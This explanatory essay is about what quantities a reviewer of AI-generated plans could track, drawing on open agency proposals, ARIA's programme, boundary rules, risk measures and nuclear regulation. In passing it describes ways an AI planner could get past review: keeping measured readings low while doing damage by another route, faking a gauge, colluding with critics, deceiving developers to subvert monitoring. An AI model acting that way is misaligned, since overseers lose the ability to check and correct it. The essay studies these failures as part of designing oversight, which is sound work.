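# Which quantities should a reviewer of AI-generated plans track?

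## What does a reviewer of AI-generated plans do?

In AI safety, plan review means that a plan reviewer assesses a plan written by an AI system, called the planner, before anyone carries it out. The reviewer may be a person, a committee or a separate AI system, and can approve the plan, reject it or send it back for changes. The practice is older than AI. For example, a hospital's ethics committee reads a trial protocol before a doctor enrols the first patient. When an AI system writes the protocol, the committee may face far more pages than it has time to read, and methods that none of its members has used.

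A reviewer in that position could instead track a few quantities, chosen because they would change if the plan were heading for a catastrophe. Whether any short list can be enough is an open question.

### The open agency arrangement

Eric Drexler proposed separating planning from action in AI systems, an arrangement he called an open agency. Much writing on AI risk instead pictures a single powerful agent that forms its plans internally and then acts on them. *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025) divides the work into four roles. Generative models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, with advice from AI systems that compete to find problems. Specialised agents carry out limited steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Other systems monitor spending, milestones and compliance with regulations, and report to people who can revise the plan.

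Drexler's small-scale example is travel booking. Someone asks a chatbot for several itineraries, a second system points out that one of them allows only forty minutes to change planes, the traveller picks another, and a booking tool makes those reservations and does nothing else. Drexler thinks the same pattern extends to building a factory or developing a drug. In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he compares it to how organisations already run large projects. For example, no single person understood everything about the spacecraft that reached the Moon.

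One large model could in principle fill all the roles in this arrangement, but then the critic might share the planner's flaws or cooperate with it. Drexler argues that collusion gets harder when there are more systems, when they differ more, when the channels between them are narrower, and when a single defector can expose the rest. He draws this from elementary game theory and from the behaviour of auditors and competitors. It is a reason to build the critics separately from the planner, though he offers no test of how much separation is enough.

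*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), by David Dalrymple, a software engineer who writes as davidad, proposes a more formal version. AI systems would first help people build a predictive model of the world, which people would check. Other systems would help stakeholders state what they want in the terms of that model. A search would then produce candidate strategies, and a solver would pick a compromise that nobody could improve for one stakeholder without making another worse off. The stakeholders would receive reports on the proposed strategy and on the course the world would take under the status quo. They would then decide, by a weighted vote or another procedure they preferred, whether to proceed. The approved strategy would hand most of the practical work to agents with narrow tasks and short time limits.

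In March 2024 davidad added a note calling this draft largely outdated. By then he had moved the work to ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. ARIA (2024) described the aim of his programme there as a "gatekeeper" AI, a separate system that would keep other AI agents within agreed limits when they did a job such as balancing an electricity grid. In May 2026 the programme's current director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely, and that the programme had moved £18 million from machine-learning work into tools for mathematical modelling and verification. The 2022 architecture therefore remains a design, but its review step is still a usable description of the reviewer's job, which is to compare the world with the plan to the world without it and decide between them.

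### Why reading every step fails

A plan of this kind has a goal, a series of steps, a person or agent assigned to each step, a schedule and a budget. A good one also has rules for what to do when a step fails. A plan to develop a drug might involve ordering chemicals, hiring a contract laboratory, running several hundred assays and opening a clinical trial, with instructions to drop any compound that damages liver cells. The reviewer sees the plan together with the critics' objections and a forecast of the consequences. The reviewer may also see sample trajectories, which are simulated runs of events from start to finish. One use ARIA wants for its review tools is going through these samples with the help of AI assistants.

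The reviewer may not see how the planner arrived at the plan. Drexler accepts that the models working on a proposal may exchange messages that no person can interpret. He asks for clarity in the proposal itself, where each step has to be concrete enough for another agent to execute, and he would have evaluators favour plans whose explanations stand up to scrutiny. However, an agent may be able to execute a step that the reviewer does not understand. For example, an agent can hold a mixture at 140 degrees for six hours, but a reviewer who knows no chemistry cannot work out from that instruction what will be in the flask at the end.

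Length is the simpler difficulty. Ammann cites a test, published by the research group Epoch AI in April 2026, in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit on its own. Human engineers would have needed an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. If a plan has 4,000 steps and a careful reader spends five minutes on each, one pass takes 333 hours, or about eight working weeks. That pass covers only individual steps, and 4,000 steps make roughly eight million pairs. For example, step 212 might be to buy laboratory equipment, and step 3,050 might be to move an inspection to the following year. Each looks routine, but the combination could be dangerous.

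Length alone does not rule out line-by-line review. Google's codebase runs to several billion lines, and by davidad's account at least three people have reviewed every one of them. But software engineers mostly review small changes in languages they know, and they can test a change before release and often undo it afterwards. A reviewer facing a long plan with unfamiliar methods may have none of these advantages. Unaided judgement may not be enough either, since davidad calls the informal ways in which people evaluate outcomes "buggy and inconsistent" and expects them to do worse with plans. An AI assistant can help, though he warned in the same notes that reading a language model's account of a formal document does not replace understanding the document itself. Language models have improved considerably since he wrote that, but a reviewer who relies on a summary still has to trust whatever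 produced it.

Ammann argues that if machines can check an enormous design against a specification, people should concentrate on the specification and the assumptions behind it, because an error in either makes the machines' work worthless. A plan reviewer would therefore decide which consequences matter and how to measure them before opening the plan.

### What a summary variable is

A summary variable is one quantity that compresses many details of a plan's predicted consequences into something a reviewer can judge. In *Davidad’s Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie repeat davidad's example that a person with no deep understanding of music can still protect their hearing by making sure the sound level stays below 80 decibels. The decibel reading leaves out the melody, the words and the number of musicians, but it measures the one feature of the sound that bears on hearing damage.

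A number like this means little until someone has made three choices. As a second example, suppose a city's reservoir holds 100 days of water. A planner proposes new wells and a new rule for sharing the supply, and forecasts that the city will have 70 days of water left in September. Whether that is a good result depends on those choices.

The first choice is the baseline, the course of events against which the reviewer measures the plan's effects. Measured against today, the plan costs the city 30 days of water. But suppose a drought would cut the reserve to 60 days if the city did nothing. Measured against inaction, the plan adds 10. If X is the summary variable and T the date at which the reviewer reads it, the calculation is

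effect of the plan = X(with the plan, at T) − X(in the baseline, at T).

Both davidad's reports to stakeholders and the newer ARIA programme compare a plan with what would happen without it. Ammann gives the example of a specification that sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". Doing nothing is a natural first baseline, although every baseline has faults.

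The formula also contains T, the time horizon. If the new wells slowly drain the groundwater, the city might have 20 days of reserve after ten years with the plan and 55 without it, so a gain of 10 days in the first September would become a loss of 35. The horizon over which a reviewer counts effects is easy to confuse with the period during which an agent may act, but the two are separate. In their account of davidad's scheme, Kolly and Segerie suggest limiting the system in charge to perhaps a week and the narrow agents under it to a minute, whereas davidad considered decades for the system in charge in his own draft. Such limits bound the agent's activity but not the damage, since an agent that runs for one minute can open a valve that nobody can close.

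Someone must also decide whose welfare or power the variable counts. The 70 days in September might be an average over two districts of equal size, with 110 days in the north and 30 in the south, where inaction would have left each with 60. The plan would then raise the average by 10 days but halve the south's water. Kolly and Segerie consider this one of the hard political problems in davidad's scheme, because the stakeholders might be countries, religions, companies or people not yet born, and the scheme doesn't specify how much weight each would get. The problem is worse for measures of power. If the plan gives one company control of every valve in the city, the company gains roughly as much power as the districts lose, so a variable that adds the two together will barely change.

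### States, actions and values

Researchers who try to define such quantities exactly use a few terms, mostly from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and reward. A state is a description of the world at one moment, in as much detail as the problem needs. For the reservoir, it might include the water level, the condition of the pumps and the weather. An action is something an agent can do in a state, such as opening a valve. A model of the world gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and the action taken.

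A policy is a rule for choosing actions. In the notation that Kolly and Segerie explain, it takes everything the agent has done and observed so far and returns a probability for each possible next action. Observations are separate from states because an agent may see only part of the world. For example, the gauge can read 70 days while the reservoir holds 50. A plan that specified a response to every contingency would be a policy. Real plans leave gaps, which the agents carrying them out fill with their own policies.

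The probability of an outcome depends on the starting state, the policy and the model. A reviewer can estimate it by running the model many times. If the city runs dry in 20 of 1,000 simulated trajectories, the estimate is 2 per cent. If three credible models give 1, 2 and 9 per cent, a reviewer can average them or plan for the worst. The mathematics that davidad favours does the latter. It keeps a whole set of models and requires guarantees that hold across all of them, so the reviewer would use 9 per cent. This protects the reviewer against choosing the wrong model from the set, but not if every model in the set omits the crack in the dam.

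The last term is the value of a state for a goal: how well an agent that starts in that state could achieve the goal if it acted as well as possible. For a goal that an agent either reaches or misses, the value is a probability,

V(s, G) = the highest probability of reaching goal G from state s, over all available policies.

If the goal is to supply every household with water through August, the best policy might succeed 95 per cent of the time with 60 days of water and a working backup pump, but only 70 per cent of the time with the same water and a broken pump. The two states differ in value for this goal because value depends on what the agent could still do as well as on the water level. A high value doesn't imply moral approval. A state in which a thief holds the keys to a house has a high value for the thief's goal and a low one for the owner's.

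### Five candidate quantities

A reviewer could track five summary variables. Deaths are the people the plan would kill in addition to those who would die in the baseline. Irreversibility is the extent to which the plan would change the world in ways nobody could later undo, or could undo only slowly or with great difficulty. A gain in resources or access is the increase in money, computing power, equipment, permissions or authority that the plan would bring to the planner or anyone else. Loss of human oversight is the reduction in people's ability to see what the AI systems are doing, correct them and stop them. Lost options are the choices open to people today that the plan would close off, including some they may come to want only once they know more.

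## Could a short list of quantities ever be enough?

A reviewer who tracks five quantities assumes that any catastrophic plan would change at least one of them. In his 2022 draft, davidad gave a precise version of this assumption and called it the deontic sufficiency hypothesis. He conjectured that a small set of deontic rules, meaning rules about what someone may and may not do, could keep humanity safe even if it left out most of what people value.

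The hypothesis is that a world-model's trajectories have certain features, each with a value of zero or below, that people can understand and that technology within the reach of science could keep all near zero. Under this hypothesis, if all the features stay near zero, we can be reasonably confident that existential safety is highly probable. Existential safety means roughly that humanity neither dies out nor permanently loses its chance of a good future.

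### The hypothesis clause by clause

The features describe whole trajectories, so they can register events that leave no trace at the end. If a reservoir runs dry in July and refills by September, its level on the last day looks normal, but a feature that counts days without water would show the shortage. The trajectories are also finite, so damage after the time horizon affects a feature only if the feature measures an earlier sign of it, such as falling groundwater. People have to understand the model as well as the features, or a feature labelled "deaths" might count something else without their noticing.

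Zero is the best possible score. davidad gives no formula for a particular feature, but one for deaths could be

f(trajectory) = −max(0, deaths with the plan − deaths in the baseline).

A plan that causes 40 extra deaths scores −40, and a plan that saves 1,000 lives scores 0. Because scores can't rise above zero, a planner can't use a benefit on one feature to offset harm on another. It can still offset harm within a feature, so a plan that kills 40 people and saves 1,000 others also scores 0 unless the reviewer counts the two groups separately. The formula's subtraction follows a footnote in which davidad says that, for an initial period after deployment, he would score only the difference the AI's own actions make.

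The safety clause contains two separate allowances for error. Suppose reviewers are 90 per cent confident that their list is complete enough, and a plan that passes a complete list has a 99 per cent chance of being safe. They can then count on a plan that passes their list being safe with a probability of at least 0.90 × 0.99, or about 89 per cent. Most of the shortfall comes from doubt about the list. In *A list of core AI safety problems*, davidad accepts that nobody will know enough about the world to prove that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, so he aims for a guaranteed limit on the probability of one.

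Under the clause, a plan that passes should be safe, but some safe plans may fail, so the list can err towards caution. davidad looks for a property stronger than "don't kill everyone" and much weaker than all the principles people would endorse after ideal reflection. He would include a minimum of good things, such as everyone having access to enough resources to maintain their previous standard of living.

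The feasibility clause rules out a list that prohibits every change to the world. Such a list would probably stop an AI system from causing a catastrophe, but it would also stop the system from doing anything useful. davidad expects that if his approach fails, the most likely result is an AI that does nothing. A commenter on Kolly and Segerie's article doubted that davidad's methods could show even a robot factory to be safe, and thought that AI systems would need to manage at least that much to be worth having.

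davidad's main historical argument is that laws, which are also formal and incomplete lists of prohibited things, seem to have done much to reduce harm. This is good evidence that an incomplete list can help. It is weaker evidence that one can suffice, because legislators usually close a loophole after someone has used it, and courts can interpret a statute that its authors worded badly. Neither remedy is available after an extinction.

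He also proposes having AI systems look for gaps in advance by searching for trajectories that satisfy every item on the current list but that people would strongly disapprove of. Each one they found would show what to add to the list. If they found none, the list might be complete, or the search might have been too weak.

### What the 80-decibel limit shows

davidad's comparison with hearing makes the hypothesis easier to believe, since the same 80-decibel limit works for a string quartet and a pneumatic drill. It shows that a person can control a danger without understanding the source, provided that the danger acts through one measurable quantity. It also shows that a crude limit can be useful, since it excludes some loud passages that would have done no harm.

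But the decibel limit is an easy example, because doctors have learned from many cases of hearing loss how loud sound damages hearing. A catastrophe could happen in several ways, some of which nobody has seen. The limit also protects only hearing, so a concert that stays within it could still harm people in other ways, such as through a fire.

Another difference is that a planner searching through thousands of plans for one that passes review may find one that keeps the readings low and does the damage by another route, whereas composers do not try to deafen an audience while keeping the meter low. The planner may find such a plan without any wish to deceive, because the search favours whatever passes.

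### Boundaries as a candidate

To choose what went on the list, davidad drew on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant, who had been trying to define boundaries mathematically. A boundary separates the inside of a living thing or a group from its surroundings. People have boundaries, and animals, institutions and nations have them to some degree. The AI would not be allowed to break these boundaries.

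Kolly and Segerie explain that he hoped to express most of the list through Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens the inside of something from the outside. Once an observer knows the state of the blanket, looking at the outside tells them nothing more about the inside:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket).

For a person, the blanket would be roughly the skin and the senses. Speech gets inside in the ordinary way, through the ears, whereas a bullet breaks the blanket.

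A rule that protects boundaries should cover pandemics and violence, because a virus or an attacker comes from outside. Cancer develops inside the blanket, so an AI that tried to prevent it would have to cross the boundary it was supposed to preserve. For this reason, davidad told Kolly and Segerie that his system probably could not be used to make sure people don't die of cancer.

Boundary violations and deaths are different variables. Suppose a plan closes a city's cancer-screening clinics to pay for new pumps. This violates nobody's boundaries, but deaths rise over twenty years. A reviewer who tracked only boundary violations would count zero and miss the deaths.

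In the online dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?*, davidad agreed that boundaries would not be sufficient for safety, and that someone would have to specify clean water, clean air and a small number of other things separately. He also pointed out that an overzealous protector of boundaries would stop a surgeon from cutting through a patient's skin to remove a tumour, even with the patient's consent. Critch hoped to solve this with "boundary protocols", under which people could agree to let others cross their boundaries. davidad thought these would be better than his own version if they worked, but did not see how to do the mathematics.

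Someone would also have to decide how much can cross a boundary before it counts as a violation. One commenter on the dialogue asked whether the carbon dioxide in a person's breath violates a neighbour's boundary, and whether a little alcohol in someone's food violates theirs. The hypothesis only requires features to stay near zero, so breath need not be a violation. But people would then have to choose a number for "near", separately for toxins, noise, radiation and everything else that passes between them.

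### Safety, influence and options

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) suggest a shorter list in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center. Their main problem is how to make an AI system reveal what it knows when the evidence people see, such as a camera feed, may be misleading. In an appendix on what people could do with a solution, they suggest judging futures by whether an AI keeps humans safe, gains flexible influence on their behalf, and preserves option value, the worth of keeping choices open until people know more.

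The procedure begins with judgements an ordinary person can make. Someone looks at several versions of the next 24 hours and asks simple questions about each, such as whether they ate and whether anyone shot them. They then choose which future version of themselves they would most trust to make the next decision. That person chooses a successor in the same way, and so on. The last person in the chain judges the plan by its long-term results, so nobody alive today would have to say what a good world looks like in a thousand years. In practice the AI would predict all these choices, and would need only a rough idea of what people far in the future might want.

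Christiano and colleagues give a reason simple questions might be enough. If the world is going well, it should be obvious whether people are alive and healthy. If a reviewer can't tell whether the people in a forecast count as alive, something has already gone wrong. A plan reviewer could therefore treat an unclear answer about basic safety as a bad one.

Unlike davidad, whose boundary rules set limits, Christiano and colleagues also want the AI to acquire influence, because it may have to compete with other AI systems that are seeking power. If no AI could gain influence over the far future, they would be content for theirs not to try. So a gain in resources or access can be a danger sign or part of a plan's purpose, depending on who ends up in control. A reviewer who records only the size of the gain will confuse the two.

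The proposal depends on four assumptions. First, it must be relatively easy to keep people safe and fairly happy while the AI pursues complicated plans to gain influence and keep options open. Second, people must accept a future in which AI systems provide the basics and mostly wait for humans to work out what else they want. Third, the AI must be able to do basic reasoning about what people want and will say later. Fourth, the people involved must be basically reasonable. The first assumption is the hardest to grant in plan review, and a reviewer has to check it for each plan, because a plan that gains resources quickly may do so at the expense of the people it is meant to keep safe.

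The proposal also has a gap, which its authors discuss at length. Suppose a brilliant marketer who only wants more paperclips in the world designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after watching it, a viewer decides to devote their life to making paperclips. A 24-hour check would find nothing wrong. Christiano and colleagues suggest comparing many futures that look equally good beforehand. In most of them the viewer sees a different advertisement and never comes to love paperclips, so the odd result counts for little.

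But the average can mislead too. If most possible mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, ordinary air would be the exception, and following the average would lead to madness. The authors would add a preference for the conditions to which humans are adapted. They say the whole approach needs much more work.

### Does the list have to last?

One reader of the boundary proposal objected that no finitely specified set of rules would ensure existential safety. In his example, AI systems take over the whole economy, wait until people have forgotten how to run it, and then stop maintaining it. People die because they can no longer support themselves, even though nobody has broken into anyone's body or home. A defender of boundaries replied that if the AI had promised to support people, stopping would be a kind of theft. That reply may be right, but it makes the rule longer, because someone must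 now specify which promises count and what happens when nobody made one.

davidad's hope was more modest than a permanent set of rules. According to Kolly and Segerie, he was optimistic about finding a list that would keep people safe for a few weeks, until a better solution replaced it. This makes the hypothesis much easier to believe, since many slow disasters cannot happen in a few weeks. However, Kolly and Segerie warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky, and davidad's own draft allowed for decades.

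A time limit also helps only if people can still replace the list when the period ends. In the automated economy example, people become more dependent on AI systems every week even though no boundary is crossed. By the time anyone wants new rules, the AI systems may be the only ones able to carry them out. A temporary list therefore has to track whether people are keeping their oversight and options, even if it leaves out much else.

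### ARIA's change of course

Nobody has yet tested the hypothesis on a realistic plan. Kolly and Segerie proposed starting with a toy version in a video game. In a later review posted under their article, one of them wrote that the lack of prototypes was his main reason for not recommending this kind of work to policymakers.

ARIA, which took up davidad's work, has since changed direction. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He thought general models would soon have many of the skills that his programme was about to pay specialised teams to develop, so ARIA cancelled that phase. His leading idea for a demonstration was a firewall with a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification, which would protect the internet connections of power grids and water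 systems. He had handed the programme to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026, as ARIA reported in *Term-limited by design* (2026).

In the programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann concentrates on verification tools, with cybersecurity as the first application. With agreement on a gatekeeper now less likely, she also puts more weight on societal resilience. The idea of limiting harm survives in her example of a specification that compares a plan with doing nothing. One way to write it is

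P(harm with the plan) − P(harm if nobody acts) ≤ δ,

where δ is the largest increase in risk that people will accept. If a city has a 2 per cent chance of running out of water when nobody acts, and δ is half a percentage point, the plan passes at 2.5 per cent or below. If the chance without action is 30 per cent, a plan with a 30.4 per cent chance of disaster also passes, so a reviewer should look at the total as well as the difference.

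The formula doesn't specify which harms to include. Ammann treats that as a question for the people affected, and the programme's plans include research on how those people could deliberate about acceptable risks. Better verification tools would help a reviewer check a plan against a list of harms, but people would still have to decide which harms to list.

### Four tests for a summary variable

Until someone shows that a particular list is sufficient, a reviewer can still judge the candidates. The strengths and weaknesses of these proposals suggest four tests. A summary variable should cover the harm, be possible to estimate before the event, still allow useful plans, and be hard to fake.

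To apply the coverage test, a reviewer lists the ways a plan could end in catastrophe and asks which of them would change a given variable. An armed attack would change a measure of boundary violations, for example, but the slow takeover of an economy might not. Each route to catastrophe should change at least one variable on the list, but the same variable doesn't have to cover them all.

The reviewer also needs an estimate while there is still time to stop the plan. It is fairly easy to forecast whether people will have food tomorrow, but much harder to forecast whether an advertisement will change someone's values in five years. The reviewer would get little warning from a variable that depended on the harder forecast.

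For the third test, which follows from the feasibility clause, a reviewer can apply the variable to plans people already accept, such as a vaccination campaign or the repair of a dam, and count how many it rules out. If it rules out most of them, reviewers will probably start to ignore it.

For the last test, the reviewer considers the easiest way for a planner to obtain a good reading. If the reviewer relies on one gauge in the reservoir, altering the gauge may be easier than saving water. Checking the taps in 500 homes makes faking harder. As a precaution, Christiano and colleagues also recommend that the person who evaluates a future not be one of the people living in it, so that an AI can't improve its score by making those people easy to please. A planner may also leave the readings accurate and sacrifice something that the list omits, so a list can be incomplete even if its variables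 are hard to fake.

These tests conflict. "Harm to people" covers almost everything, but nobody can estimate it from a plan with much precision. "Orders of dangerous pathogens" is easy to check in advance but covers only one route to harm. Adding variables improves coverage but makes reviewers reject more good plans. If each variable leads a reviewer to wrongly reject 5 per cent of good plans, and the errors are independent, a reviewer using five variables will reject about 23 per cent of good plans (1 − 0.95⁵), and one using twenty will reject about 64 per cent. This is a reason to keep the list short and choose each variable carefully. Deaths are among the last things to appear when a plan goes wrong, even though they seem the obvious place to start.

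## How should deaths be counted, and why do nuclear reviewers track something earlier?

Everyone alive today will eventually die, so a reviewer who counts deaths needs a time horizon. Over 150 years, the same number of a city's present residents will die whether or not a plan poisons their water next spring. Over one year, the totals differ by the number of people the poison kills. A reviewer could count lost years of life instead, but would have to accept that a child's death counts for more than a grandparent's.

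The simplest variable is the number of people who would die within the horizon under the plan but would survive past it in the baseline. This count doesn't subtract the people a plan saves, so the planner can't use them to hide the people it kills. However, a forecast usually gives several possible numbers, each with a probability. The reviewer has to reduce these to something they can compare with a limit, and different methods can rank the same plans in opposite orders.

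### Averages, thresholds and worst cases

Suppose plan X will kill 10 people for certain. Plan Y will probably kill nobody, but it has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a million.

The most familiar summary is the expected number of deaths. The reviewer multiplies each possible number of deaths by its probability and adds the results:

E(D) = Σ n × P(D = n).

Expected deaths are 10 × 1 = 10 for plan X and 1,000,000 × 0.00001 = 10 for plan Y. Expected deaths are convenient because they add up across plans. A reviewer who approves 50 plans with 10 expected deaths each should expect 500 deaths, even if the same storm could wreck several plans at once. But a reviewer who sees only the number 10 can't tell whether a plan is certain to kill 10 people or has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million.

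The reviewer could instead choose a number of deaths and estimate the probability of exceeding it. The chance of more than 50 deaths is zero for X and 1 in 100,000 for Y. A single threshold gives only one point, so engineers who assess dams and chemical plants often draw a whole curve, called an F–N curve. It plots the number of deaths, N, on the horizontal axis and the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least N people, F, on the vertical axis. With probabilities in place of frequencies, the curve for X stays at 1 up to 10 deaths and then drops to zero, while the curve for Y stays at 1 in 100,000 up to a million deaths. On linear axes, the area under each curve is 10, the expected number of deaths.

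A reviewer can draw a limit on the same chart. For example, they might accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing 10 or more people, a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 1,000 or more, and a 1-in-100-million chance of killing a million or more. Plan X would exceed the limit at 10 deaths, and plan Y would exceed it at a million. Along this line, the acceptable probability falls tenfold for every tenfold rise in deaths. A reviewer who especially wants to avoid large disasters would draw a steeper line.

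A percentile is simpler but can mislead badly. The 99th percentile is the number of deaths that a plan has a 99 per cent chance of not exceeding. It is 10 for plan X and 0 for plan Y, so a reviewer who relied on it would conclude that Y was harmless. A planner could pass this test by making its disasters rarer than 1 in 100, much as some traders have kept their losses just outside a percentile limit.

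Expected shortfall avoids this problem by averaging over the worst cases. If plan Y has 100,000 equally likely outcomes, the worst 1 per cent are the worst 1,000. A million people die in one of these and nobody dies in the other 999, so the average is 1,000 deaths, compared with 10 for plan X.

| Measure | Plan X | Plan Y |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of more than 50 deaths | 0 | 1 in 100,000 |
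| 99th percentile | 10 | 0 |
| Average over the worst 1 per cent | 10 | 1,000 |
| Average over the worst 0.01 per cent | 10 | 100,000 |

The average number of deaths under plan Y depends heavily on which outcomes the reviewer includes. It is 10 across all outcomes and a million across the worst 0.001 per cent. A reviewer should therefore choose what fraction of the worst outcomes to average over before seeing any plans, and it would help to look at more than one fraction.

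People can reasonably disagree about whether Y is worse than X. If every death matters equally, the two seem equally bad, and someone who always avoids the large disaster will sometimes accept more expected deaths to do so. One argument that Y is worse is that a million deaths would overwhelm hospitals and governments, causing further deaths. But a complete forecast would already include those deaths, giving plan Y more than 10 expected deaths. This argument is stronger for extinction, since people can learn from a disaster only if some survive it.

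It also makes practical sense to look at the tail separately, because forecasts are least reliable there. If a reviewer simulates plan Y 1,000 times, there is a 99 per cent chance that the disaster won't occur in any of the runs. The reviewer would need about 300,000 runs without a disaster to be 95 per cent confident that its probability is below 1 in 100,000, assuming the model is right. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the model has left something out and the true probability is 1 in 1,000. Expected deaths then rise from 10 to about 20, and more runs of the same model would not reveal the increase.

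### Casualty thresholds in AI rules

Legislators and AI companies have set casualty thresholds for catastrophe. California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A frontier model is one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

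The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight. In the last case, the model must carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original act set its threshold at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The amendment lowered the casualty threshold to more than 50 people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended text from the New York State Senate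 follows California's wording closely. OpenAI set a much higher threshold in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, which defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

California's number also changed during drafting. An earlier version of the bill, which staff analysed for the California State Assembly, set the line at more than 100 people. Legislators later halved it, though no new evidence had shown that AI disasters would be less deadly. They choose such a number to decide when legal duties begin.

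In California, those duties fall mainly on large developers. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law defines what developers must look for, but the California Legislature left them to forecast which capabilities could pose such a risk and decide how to assess them.

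The law also gives no probability for a "foreseeable and material" risk. Two reviewers could agree that plan Y has a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing a million people and still disagree about whether that risk is material. To use the legal threshold, a plan reviewer would have to turn it into a rule such as

P(more than 50 deaths or serious injuries by time T) ≤ p,

and would have to choose both T and p. The rule would also give the same score to plan Y and to a plan with a 1-in-100,000 chance of killing 51 people, although plan Y has almost 20,000 times as many expected deaths.

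Some parts of the definition would distort a forecast. If a plan caused 200 separate accidents that each killed 40 people, 8,000 people would die without any single incident reaching the threshold. California also excludes lawful activity by the federal government and risks from information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form. These exclusions may be a fair way for a law to limit a developer's duties, but a reviewer estimating how many people a plan will kill should count those deaths too.

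California's incident-reporting rules have a related weakness. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or bodily injury, or leads to the harm in the definition of catastrophic risk. New York's definition has the same condition, as IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* shows. Both states also include one earlier sign. Even if nobody has been hurt, a developer must report a model that deceives the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases catastrophic risk.

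OpenAI's framework also tracks something that comes before deaths, namely a model's capabilities. The company tests, for example, whether a model could help a novice make a known biological weapon, and adds safeguards if it could. These capabilities are a surrogate, a quantity that a reviewer tracks in place of the harm that matters because it appears earlier or is easier to estimate.

### How American regulators review a change to a reactor

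Nuclear regulators have much more experience with surrogates. Suppose the owner of an American nuclear plant wants to test a backup pump every six months instead of every three. If the change affects the terms of the plant's licence, the owner has to apply to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018), describes one acceptable way to justify such a change.

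Nuclear regulators' review of plant changes is the closest working precedent for plan review. The plant's owner proposes a change and supplies the analysis, and the agency's staff compare the plant with and without the change. The owner must also show that the methods and data are good enough for the decision.

The numbers in the guide come from safety goals the agency set in 1986. Under these goals, a plant should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the other risks of death that people face. For example, if someone who lives nearby has a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of dying in another kind of accident, the plant should add at most 1 in 2 million to that chance. A separate goal covers deaths from cancer, which may come many years after an accident.

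An owner who checked a change directly against these goals would have to forecast how much radioactive material would escape, where the wind would carry it, how quickly people would leave and how many would fall ill. The NRC accepts this approach in principle, but warns that the extra methods, assumptions and uncertainties would need more attention. The guide therefore uses two surrogates that come earlier in the accident.

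Core damage frequency is how often, on average, a reactor would have an accident that severely damages the fuel in its core. It stands in for the risk of dying from cancer. Large early release frequency is how often, on average, a reactor would have an accident in which radioactive material escapes from the containment building quickly, with little to reduce the amount, before evacuation and other emergency measures can take effect. It stands in for the risk of dying soon after the accident.

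A reviewer can get from the release frequency to a neighbour's risk of early death by multiplying:

risk of early death ≈ large early release frequency × P(death | large early release).

Suppose the neighbour would have a 3 per cent chance of dying after such a release. If the release frequency is 1 in 100,000 per year, the neighbour's yearly risk is 3 in 10 million, which is below the limit of 1 in 2 million. The release frequency works as a surrogate for this risk as long as the 3 per cent is about right. If so many people moved to the area that nobody could evacuate in time, the neighbour's chance of dying after a release would rise, but the release frequency would stay the same.

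Engineers estimate both frequencies with a probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, such as a fire, an earthquake or a broken pipe, and work out which further failures would have to follow each one to cause core damage. For example, a plant might lose its outside power once in 50 years. If the backup generators then fail 1 time in 100, and the batteries 1 time in 20, all three will fail about once in 100,000 years. No reactor has run long enough to measure that rate directly, so engineers calculate it using records of generator and battery failures.

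The multiplication is right only if each probability takes account of the failures before it. A flood that knocks out the outside power may also soak the generators and the batteries. A reviewer who multiplied the ordinary failure rates of all three would then greatly underestimate how likely the accident is.

### The numerical limits

The NRC sorts proposed changes by how much they would increase each frequency. An owner has to meet both sets of limits, which apply to each reactor for each year of operation.

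| Increase in core damage frequency | Increase in large early release frequency | What the agency does |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 in 1 million | Less than 1 in 10 million | Considers the change without requiring a calculation of the total risk |
| 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million | Considers the change only if the total is below 1 in 10,000 for core damage, or 1 in 100,000 for a large early release |
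| More than 1 in 100,000 | More than 1 in 1 million | Does not normally consider the change |

Suppose that testing the pump less often would raise a reactor's core damage frequency from 40 to 43 in a million. The agency would consider the change, because the increase falls in the middle row and the total is below 100 in a million. If the frequency rose from 40 to 55 in a million, the agency would not normally consider the change, even though the total would still be well below 100. If there were evidence that the total may be considerably higher than 100 in a million, the agency would look for ways to reduce the total, even if the proposed increase were tiny.

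A plan reviewer could likewise limit both the total danger and any increase in it. Limiting only the increase would let a planner add to a danger that was already too large, while limiting only the total would let a planner raise the danger all the way to the limit in one step.

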